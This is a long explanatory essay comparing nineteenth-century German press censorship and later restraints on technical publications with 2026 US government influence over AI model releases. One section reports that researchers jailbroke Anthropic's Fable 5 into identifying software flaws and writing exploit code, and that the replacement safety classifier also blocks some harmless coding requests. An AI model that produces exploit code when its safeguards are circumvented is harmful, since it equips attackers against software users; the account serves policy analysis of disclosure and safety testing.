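Pamphlets were cheap to print and easy to hide, and many that no censor would have passed were published anyway, either abroad or by press owners who took the risk. Some of the people who printed and sold them were punished. In his letter of January 1833, Campe listed recent cases for Heine, including the two in Württemberg. Carl Körner, a Frankfurt bookseller, had gone to prison for six weeks for selling a few brochures. Volkhart, an Augsburg printer, had received nine years for printing two works by a writer called Große, although he offered to swear that he had neither read them nor guessed what was in them. Campe was repeating trade news to one of his authors, so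 he may have had some details wrong.

The ordinary penalties were lighter but could still ruin a shop. In Austria a bookseller who dealt in banned works risked a fine of up to 500 florins and three months' detention, and a repeat offender could lose his licence. Campe wrote in 1837 that Prussia fined booksellers 50 thalers for a first sale and 200 for a second, and closed the business after a third.

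These were punishments after publication, but the approval rule depended on them, since printers would often have ignored the censor if doing so carried no risk. Nobody seems to have counted the printers who turned down jobs because they had heard of cases like Volkhart's.

The losses also fell unevenly by political opinion. Brophy (2024), in *Print markets and political dissent*, argues that publishers made liberalism an unstoppable political force, but that republican and democratic ideas never entered the mainstream because governments treated them as crimes and kept them from the wider audience they needed. His study covers 1819 to 1874. Approval before printing had ended for nearly half of that period, so he is describing the effect of police and courts as well as censors. Radicals' small numbers and the wariness of better-off readers also held them back.

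The displacement claim is about half right for pamphlets. A determined author could usually get one into print somewhere, and a well-connected buyer could usually find it. But there were fewer copies, they were riskier to handle, and they rarely reached the poor readers many radicals were writing for.

### Long books and the Young Germany ban

Books long enough to escape the federal approval rule had the best chance of reaching readers, and the main danger to them was a ban on the finished book. On 10 December 1835 the Federal Assembly went further and acted against a whole group of writers, known as Young Germany. It named Heine, Karl Gutzkow, Heinrich Laube, Ludolf Wienbarg and Theodor Mundt, and told the states to use their laws with full severity against anyone who wrote, published, printed or distributed the group's works.

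The Assembly objected to the writers' attacks on religion and conventional morals, and also to their choice of form. In its resolution, Liedtke notes, the Assembly stressed that they had put their ideas into literary works "accessible to all classes of readers". The twenty-sheet rule had rested on the assumption that long books were fairly safe, which did not hold for a popular novel.

The ban did not silence the better-known members of the group. Austria's lists for 1821 to 1848 include 27 entries for Gutzkow and 19 for Mundt, and a writer had to keep producing work to collect so many. The totals do not, however, separate the years before 1835 from those after. Holtz cites studies, including recent ones of Gutzkow and Heine, that find authors and publishers could even profit from censorship by bargaining with officials and marketing cleverly. But these men were already well known when the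 ban came, and their publishers were willing to take trouble over them. A beginner in 1836 had neither advantage and would have had good reason to choose a safer subject.

The claim that censorship moved publication without stopping it is close to the truth for long books, at least those by established authors. Most of these books reached German buyers somewhere, though often late or at a higher price. The claim is less true of the books' contents.

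### Works that authors changed or never wrote

Heady (2009) studied that question by comparing successive versions of six works by three prominent writers, Heine, Christian Dietrich Grabbe and Franz Grillparzer, who published in different parts of the Confederation. She found that censorship limited the themes, language and form of their works. It also led them to write evasively, and some of their evasions developed into the complex and inventive styles for which the period is known. Her method can detect changes that no list of prohibitions records, because drafts may contain passages that the author removed before any official saw them. But the sample is small, and such prominent writers were better placed than most to develop new styles in response to censorship.

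Austrian censors approved 17 manuscripts for every one they refused in 1830 and 38 for every one in 1840. Bachleitner takes this as a sign that the system's main aim, to make authors censor themselves, "was in fact fully accomplished".

That goes further than the numbers support. The same pattern would appear if authors had learned what would pass or if censors had grown milder, though Bachleitner sees no sign that the censors had. The mix of submissions may also have changed, since the category covered everything from songs printed on single sheets to theological treatises, and a growing trade would have submitted more harmless small items. Self-censorship still most likely explains much of the change, because authors knew the rules and did not want to waste a year's work, but the refusal rate does not measure how much they held back.

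The more writers censor themselves, the fewer refusals there are, so a low refusal rate can result from either a lenient system or a very effective one. Drafts, letters and diaries can sometimes show which it was, but only for a single author.

### What historians disagree about

Brophy's article *Grautöne* ("shades of grey", 2015) gives the most favourable account of the publishers. It argues that historians have relied too much on authors' vivid and plentiful complaints and have overlooked how often publishers got their books to market. Using Prussia, Saxony and the Confederation as cases, Brophy concludes that publishers dismantled the period's "information order", the system by which governments controlled what people could know. The law protected property and trade, demand for political print was strong, and some censors helped controversial texts into the shops.

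Holtz is more cautious, although she knows the Prussian files as well as anyone. In the introduction to her edition she writes that historians have little reliable knowledge of how censorship worked. No scholarly history of it covers the full period from 1819 to 1848, either for Germany as a whole or even for Prussia. The usual picture rests largely on spectacular cases and hasty generalisation. This criticism applies to both sides, since histories built on Campe's successes or Heine's grievances are equally selective.

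Brophy and Heady disagree largely because they study different things. Brophy follows books that publishers wanted to sell, so his evidence is strong but mostly covers works that existed. Heady follows texts and finds damage inside works that readers could buy. Their findings are compatible, because a publisher could defeat the censor commercially by selling a book that its author had already softened. In his later book, Brophy no longer describes a simple victory, since the liberals succeed and the radical democrats do not.

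"Dismantled" is therefore too strong a word for the system as a whole. It fits the book trade of the 1840s, when publishers were richer, presses were faster and officials were badly overstretched. It fits the 1820s much less well, and it hardly fits newspapers at all.

### What 1848 proves

Revolution broke out after 28 years of censorship, so censorship failed in its ultimate purpose of keeping the governments of 1819 secure for good. Several of those governments had already lost faith in it. In 1847 Prussia, Saxony, Württemberg and Baden all wanted each state to be free to choose press freedom, which annoyed the Austrian envoy. According to the Federal Assembly's minutes, these states had the largest book markets, so they had the most printing to supervise and the most trade to lose.

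We cannot tell from the revolution whether the rule had stopped anything, or whether censorship delayed the revolution, as its defenders might say, or caused it. A government can keep hostile newspapers off the streets for decades and still fall because of a bad harvest, a financial crisis or news from Paris. Holtz thinks that the treatment of the press in the 1840s helped to politicise the public and unite the opposition, and the quarrels over the *Rheinische Zeitung* and the Königsberg paper make that plausible. Other countries show no simple pattern. France's constitution of 1830 ruled out press censorship, yet the French overthrew their king in February 1848, while Russia, which censored more severely than Prussia, had no revolution that year.

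## What happened when governments tried to approve technical publications?

Since 1979, officials have tried to hold back an article on the hydrogen bomb, software for encrypting messages, and two scientific papers on bird flu. These cases are closer to the question of AI models because the officials worried about what readers might build, while German censors mostly worried about readers' opinions. All of this material eventually came out, but the delays and the reasons for them differed a good deal.

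### An article on the hydrogen bomb

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. The government learned of it when the magazine's managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its technical accuracy. Officials decided that much of the article was "restricted data", the Atomic Energy Act of 1954's term for all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons that the government has not declassified. The government read the law as covering the article even if, as Morland said, he had worked from public sources.

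No office had to approve the article, so the government needed a court order to stop it. According to *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), officials offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine refused, and its lawyer said it would publish unless a court intervened. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication of the restricted data, and at the end of the month he issued a preliminary injunction. He believed no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

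Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He noted that French physicists working on the chain reaction in the late 1930s had overlooked a basic point about neutrons, and no other physicist noticed for about a year. He also argued that time itself can matter, since Germany got its V-1 and V-2 weapons working too late to affect the outcome of the Second World War. He reasoned that a mistake in silencing the magazine could be corrected later, while a mistake in letting it publish might lead to nuclear war.

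The experts disagreed about whether there was still a secret to protect. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, swore that the design concepts were not in the public literature and that he did not believe scientists outside the government weapons programmes knew them. According to an opposing expert opinion quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic "secret" was in eleven lines of the manuscript, and an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could derive the idea from public documents.

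On 16 September 1979 another Madison paper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter about the bomb's design by Charles Hansen, a private enthusiast. The government dropped its effort to stop Morland's article the next day. This did not fully settle the experts' disagreement. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reported that Energy Department officials suspected sympathetic scientists at the Argonne and Livermore national laboratories of helping the writers, who insisted that they had used only public information. If the officials were right, the episode is weaker evidence that an outsider could have worked out the design alone.

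The restraint lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts that the magazine was preparing its May issue when Warren ruled and ran the article in November. The case made the article famous, and the delay probably achieved very little. A country that wanted a hydrogen bomb would have needed years to build one, and nobody has identified a country that the injunction slowed.

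Secrecy had worked much better before 1979. The United States first exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and Warren found that about 26 years later nobody had publicly and correctly described the type of design it used. Only five countries had the weapon. Most people who understood the design presumably worked for one of those governments and risked prosecution if they talked, so governments could keep the secret by controlling a small group of employees and had little need to control the press. Hydrogen bombs did not spread quickly after publication. India announced a thermonuclear test in 1998 and North Korea in 2017, decades after Morland's article became publicly available. The difficulty of obtaining the materials and building the industry seems to have held countries back more than a lack of information did.

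### Encryption software

Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. In the early 1990s the US State Department treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it, because foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could use it to hide their messages from American intelligence.

The best-known dispute began in June 1992, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, submitted an encryption program called Snuffle to the State Department to find out whether he needed a licence to publish it (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*). The department answered that he would need one to "export" the program, his mathematical paper about it or his instructions in English (Fletcher 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Later rules counted putting such a program on the internet as exporting it if foreigners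 could access it there. Since nobody could publish online for Americans only, the export rule worked as a requirement for approval before publication.

In December 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Officials there judged whether each proposed export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the department, but the regulations did not allow a court to review the final decision. By contrast, Prussian authors could challenge a censor's refusal in court after July 1843.

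The licensing rule did not cover print. Philip Karn, an engineer, tested this in 1994 with *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contains many pages of encryption programs. The State Department told him that it did not control the book because it was in the public domain. Karn then submitted a diskette containing the book's programs, and the department ruled that the diskette was a munition, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). The U.S. State Department (1995) rejected his appeal in a letter that June. Karn pointed out in his *Amended Complaint* that servers outside the United States already offered several of the programs.

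The government argued in its defence that a diskette is much easier to use than a printed page. That was true, but a patient reader could scan printed code back into a computer, as supporters of the encryption program PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") did. Phil Zimmermann had released PGP free of charge in 1991. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in January 1996. In the meantime, MIT Press published the program's entire source code as a book. When a new version came out in 1997, its makers printed that code too and sent the books to Europe legally. Volunteers there scanned the pages, corrected the errors and put an international version online.

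Herwegh had done nearly the same thing with his twenty-one sheets, putting restricted content into a format that the rule exempted. Fletcher notes that American officials had foreseen the problem and reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. But restricting books would have made the rule look much more like censorship.

In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint because it gave officials boundless discretion and lacked firm deadlines and court review. The government had argued that a program differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can directly control a computer. She replied that programmers also write source code for each other to read, and that a text does not lose its protection because it also has a practical function. She cited evidence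 that the rules had led people to censor themselves, including a 1996 National Research Council report. It found that software vendors had reason to keep their complaints about the process quiet because they depended on the officials who issued the licences.

In September 1999 the full court withdrew the opinion so that it could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). Before the rehearing, the Commerce Department relaxed the rules. From January 2000 anyone could put publicly available encryption source code online as long as they notified the government. This was seven and a half years after Bernstein had asked his question.

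The controls failed to keep strong encryption from people abroad who were determined to get it, but they had more effect on ordinary products. American companies that wanted to sell abroad often shipped versions with weakened encryption, so many customers got weaker protection without knowing or caring. This probably helped American intelligence agencies for some years, though nobody outside those agencies can say how much. The official aim was to halt or slow the spread of encryption, and the controls may have had modest success at slowing it.

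### Two papers on bird flu

The Federation of American Scientists, one of the groups that advised Judge Warren in 1979, suggested that genetic engineering might one day produce knowledge that nobody ought to publish. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 bird-flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers usually use ferrets as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. Another team, under Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, had reached a similar result by a different method.

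The two teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* by October 2011, according to *Meeting of the NSABB to Review Manuscripts on H5N1 Transmissibility Research* (2012). The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review them. The board unanimously advised that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let others repeat the experiments. On 20 December the government passed this advice to the authors and editors as a non-binding request. The official statements are in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

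The request worked for a while. Both journals voluntarily held the papers back. In January 2012 the scientists announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, which they later extended to January 2013. Neither team posted its manuscript online, although American law did not prevent it. Both teams relied on US government money for the work, which may have made them more willing to cooperate.

Public-health laboratories in the countries where the virus was circulating needed the details that the board wanted to remove, because they could use the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain early. The government had promised to find a secure way of giving the details to people with a legitimate need for them. In February the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers, to read the full and cut versions under tight security. The group concluded that nobody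 could set up such a system quickly, because so many people in so many countries would need access. They also thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details without much difficulty, because the methods were not new.

On 29 and 30 March the board met again to consider revised manuscripts, unpublished data and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further scientific clarification. The majority now thought that the papers did not show how to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals, and added that Fouchier's should not include any information that would show this. They also worried that withholding findings useful for public health would damage cooperation with other countries.

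The six dissenters thought the same manuscript would directly help someone who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted the benefit, since existing surveillance could not detect a dangerous new strain quickly enough to stop its spread, and mutations selected in a laboratory might not be the ones that arise in nature. So far as is publicly known, nobody has used either paper to cause harm. That is somewhat reassuring, but it would also be true if the paper had been dangerous and no capable person had wanted to use it.

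The government accepted the board's advice on 20 April, four months after its original request, as The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt* reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that spring and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Some of that wait was for ordinary review and revision. The papers were delayed and somewhat altered but hardly displaced, since both appeared in the journals to which they were first submitted.

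### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government, which had no law for controlling dangerous research papers and so used its export rules for goods and knowledge that could help to make weapons. In March 2012 ministers told parliament that anyone sending detailed information about the virus out of the European Union needed a licence, according to *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), part of the bird flu file of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. The ministers had already issued a limited licence so that a small group of experts could discuss the work at the Geneva meeting.

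Fouchier at first refused to apply for the export licence. He could have faced up to six years in prison, and he eventually applied under protest (Arms Control Law, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, 2015). On 19 April, the responsible state secretary, Henk Bleker, told parliament that there was no publication ban, only a document that needed an export licence (Tweede Kamer, 2012). The distinction would have made little difference to Fouchier, who could not lawfully send the paper to an American journal without the licence.

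In *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, a letter of 27 April, Bleker (2012) said that he had decided to grant the Dutch licence and had taken the American board's advice and the US government's decision into account. Washington had cleared the papers a week earlier, so the Dutch licence seems to have added almost nothing to the delay. The Dutch decision also drew on the American one.

The lasting effect was legal uncertainty. European rules exempted basic scientific research from export control, and Fouchier said his work was basic research, although at other times he presented it as a way to prevent bird flu or develop vaccines. The Erasmus Medical Center sued to overturn the licence requirement but lost in September 2013, in a ruling that meant similar studies would also need a permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In the summer of 2015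 an appeal court annulled that ruling because Erasmus had received the licence it asked for and therefore had no case. The judges did not decide whether the government had been entitled to require a licence.

An author who applies for approval and gets it may therefore lose the chance to challenge the requirement. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch expert on biosecurity, told Arms Control Law that a scientist who objected would have to go to court before applying. Few scientists would want to delay a paper for the years such a case could take.

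### What made restraint hold or fail

| Material | Who else could produce it | What a copy cost | What a reader needed to use it | How long it waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen-bomb article | A few outsiders, perhaps many scientists | One newspaper page | A state's industry and rare materials | Six months |
| Encryption programs | Cryptographers in many countries | Almost nothing | An ordinary computer | Not at all abroad for PGP; over seven years for a legal posting of Snuffle |
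| Bird-flu papers | Two teams, and others using known methods | Almost nothing | A specialised laboratory and trained virologists | Four months for official clearance |

Governments' ability to control publication seems to have depended mostly on how many people could produce the work independently. The American government could delay the bird-flu papers with a polite request because it had to persuade only two teams and two journals. Atsma, another state secretary, told parliament in a letter that even in the Netherlands, which has a strong tradition of flu research, only the Erasmus team had a permit for this kind of genetic work on highly dangerous organisms. The American government could not control encryption research this way, because foreign cryptographers did not need an American licence and anyone who learned enough mathematics could join them.

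*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out that the mutations in Fouchier's bird-flu virus already existed in wild strains, though not all in one strain. Withholding Fouchier's paper could not stop them from combining naturally, and it could have left the people watching for that combination less prepared.

Once restraint began to fail, it collapsed faster when the material was easier to copy. Prussian police who found a banned pamphlet could at least seize the copies still in the shop. In 1979 a federal case ended within a day after a local newspaper published a single letter. By the 1990s there was no stock to seize, because anyone who downloaded PGP could pass copies to everyone else.

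The equipment a reader needs affects how much harm a publication can do, whether or not anyone restrains the text. The hydrogen bomb is therefore a weaker argument for controlling publication, because the weapon stayed rare after the secret was out, so its rarity cannot have depended mainly on the secret. Restraining a text does most good in a fairly narrow set of cases, where few people can work out the content for themselves and those who want to misuse it already have everything else they need. Judge Warren thought Morland's article was such a case, and the six dissenters on the American board thought Fouchier's was. Encryption programs were not, because many people could work out the content for themselves, even though those who wanted to misuse it already had everything else they needed.

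Whether delay is useful in itself depends largely on what people do with the time. In 1979 the government spent the six months on litigation. In 2012 the researchers clarified their papers, experts from countries with the virus had a say, and the American government issued a new policy on overseeing risky research that it funded. Officials could have had most of these gains earlier if they had reviewed the experiments before anyone did them. The 2012 delay also held back findings that the Geneva group thought public health urgently needed.

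Officials in both countries came to think that the manuscript stage was too late. The American board wrote that reviewers should identify such problems early in the research. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2015), the Dutch government told parliament in October 2015 that an export licence was its only legal means of preventing publication and that it applied only at the end of a project. By then Fouchier had long since described his main result at a conference. He had also sat on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity and had consulted it when he began the project, which suggests that voluntary codes do not settle hard cases.

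The American government went further and used its control over funding. In October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous microbes in federal laboratories, the White House suspended new grants for experiments that would give flu, SARS or MERS viruses new properties of this kind (van der Bruggen 2015, *Gain-of-Function Debate*). A funding pause can prevent dangerous knowledge from being produced, which censoring manuscripts cannot do, but it doesn't stop a laboratory that can pay for its own work.

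## Who must ask permission before releasing an AI model today?

As of early December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom generally requires a developer to get a public authority's consent before releasing a frontier model. China requires something close to consent for chatbots and similar services open to the public. But in June 2026 one American company switched off its strongest models and another held back a launch because officials wanted them to, so a developer cannot tell from the law alone whether it has to ask.

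Governments influence releases in several ways. Under binding approval, the law forbids release until an authority consents, as the 1819 press law did. Under an informal veto, the company holds back a model when officials object, although no law requires it to. In voluntary testing, the company lets government experts examine a model before release but still decides whether to release it. A disclosure duty requires the company to publish information or hand it over, but gives nobody a say in the release. Americans argued for much of 2026 over whether a programme that the government called voluntary testing was really an informal veto.

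### Mythos and the White House objection

The first restriction came from a developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 7 April it said that it would release its new model Mythos only to a handful of large technology firms, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, in an arrangement it called Project Glasswing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company warned that the model might be used for cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences.

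Anthropic then planned to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The White House told the company that it opposed the plan. An unnamed official cited security and computing capacity as the reasons, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The worry about capacity was presumably that new users would leave less for existing ones. That has little to do with whether the new users were dangerous, and it meant officials were deciding who should get a scarce product.

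The objection was not a legal order, but at the end of June Anthropic still said it was coordinating the expansion of Glasswing with the government.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order does not mention other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, as grounds for covering a model.

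The other was a voluntary framework that officials were to design with developers. A developer could ask whether a model still under development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model "to other trusted partners", whom the two sides would choose together. Trusted partners get a model before the public does, so the government could have it considerably more than 30 days before ordinary customers, though news reports often shortened the provision to 30 days before release.

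Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing models. A White House official later described this as a bar on mandatory licensing, which overstates its effect. The disclaimer only prevents officials from treating Section 3 as a source of licensing power. They can still use their powers under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. Under Section 5, the order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer had little to rely on if it wanted to hold the government to the disclaimer.

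### Fable 5 goes offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, the company had to end all access to both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

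The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

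Anthropic replied that this was not unusual. When it ran the same tasks on weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It argued that if recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak became the general standard, nearly all new releases by every developer would stop. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government has not published evidence against it. In the same statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a transparent and fair procedure.

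The directive arrived after the public had been using Fable 5 for three days, so it was closer to censorship after publication than to approval before printing. It was much more effective than the German seizures because customers had no copies of the model. A rule about foreigners applied to everyone in practice, as the encryption rules of the 1990s had.

### How the models came back

On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

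Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which Anthropic had trained to catch the technique in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic said it would try to reduce these errors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

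The company also made a number of promises to the government:

- For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, officials get earlier access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand while they test.
- Anthropic will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
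- It will show officials its reports on threats and misuse before it publishes them.

The promise about threat reports comes closest to what a censor did in 1819, because officials will read a text before the public can. They will have no formal power to reject or change it.

Anthropic presented all this as a mix of existing practice and new proposals, not as conditions for getting its models back. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether the Commerce Department would have lifted the controls without them. In Senator Schiff's office's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), signed on 3 August, five Democratic senators asked what legal authority officials had for any model changes they requested while an export control was in prospect. They also asked whether an affected company would get notice, a deadline for a decision and some form of appeal.

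### GPT-5.6 waits for a green light

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

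OpenAI agreed to the request. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026), it announced a limited preview for partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. It complied because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

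The request covered the model but not the writing about it. On the day of the preview, OpenAI published its system card, the technical report it issues with a new model, including safety evaluations. The public could therefore read how GPT-5.6 had performed on tests of hacking skill before they could use it. OpenAI withheld some results until the broad release.

CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that the public would get GPT-5.6 two days later, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from a source familiar with the matter, that the administration had given the release the green light. In an interview on the day of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries. Fortune (2026) reported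 that the company had made many changes during the talks, so the public got a somewhat different product.

A White House official denied that any approval had been given: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide the timing and scope of a release. This is correct as a matter of law. But OpenAI itself spoke of a green light, and it had announced that, at officials' request, it was launching in a way it did not prefer.

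The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the system is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime and bases its case on the order of events. Two weeks before OpenAI agreed to the limited preview, the Commerce Department had forced the best models of OpenAI's main rival off the market. The think tank argues that any company would have concluded that refusing risked the same treatment.

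This explains OpenAI's incentives persuasively, but it doesn't address how the government would treat a company that refused. If a developer declined the request, launched anyway and suffered nothing, "voluntary" would be accurate. No developer is publicly known to have tried this. Until one does, "informal veto" seems the best description of what happened in June and July. "Licensing" suggests a settled procedure, which did not exist.

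### A framework that nobody outside can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the beginning of August but did not publish it. The White House would not tell Axios what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the government does not have to publicize a document just because it is unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

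The order had required secrecy only for the benchmarking process. In practice, the White House also kept the rest secret, including the choice of trusted partners and the confidentiality rules that protect a developer's model while officials hold it. The companies that attended a White House meeting that week accepted the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but much of the industry still did not know which models it covered. A month later the government had still not published the arrangement. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urged the president on 9 September to do so.

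Prussian newspaper editors had a similar problem in 1820, when the chancellor sent out confidential directions on foreign news. A large AI company is better off because it can ask officials about a particular model during development. A smaller company with no contacts in Washington may not know that it should ask.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on how the companies run themselves. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general. The companies also promised safeguards to keep AI systems out of places where they should not be, and Trump said he planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety,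 according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. By 31 December each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company that misses the date faces no penalty. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies' boards must also carry out reviews in January.

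The reported terms don't let auditors or officials hold back a model. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and the accord covers only developers that signed it. It does not replace the August framework, so a signatory with a very capable new model still has to decide whether to offer it to the government first.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has passed none of this. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 4 December there were three serious proposals on frontier models, which Hashim and colleagues compared. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what a developer would have to do before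 releasing a model.

**The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a full licensing system. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would need to have it tested by independent verification organisations (outside bodies that check models against set requirements) and then get approval. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. The act is the only one of the three that would work like article 1 of the 1819 press law.

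**The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It also relies on independent verification organisations, but it would set no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, H.R. 9925, was before the House by July, and Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, co-led that version but has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

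**The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model themselves. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

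The draft also applies much earlier than the other two. Evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities, or how much went into developing them, and could require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. American and Dutch officials concluded from the bird-flu dispute that the manuscript stage was too late for a check, and the SAFE AI Act follows the same reasoning. An evaluator under this bill would in effect have a say over models a company kept to itself, whereas a German censor had no say over what an author wrote and kept at home.

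The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it on the first day of its new session in January 2027, the delayed parts would apply from the middle of 2028.

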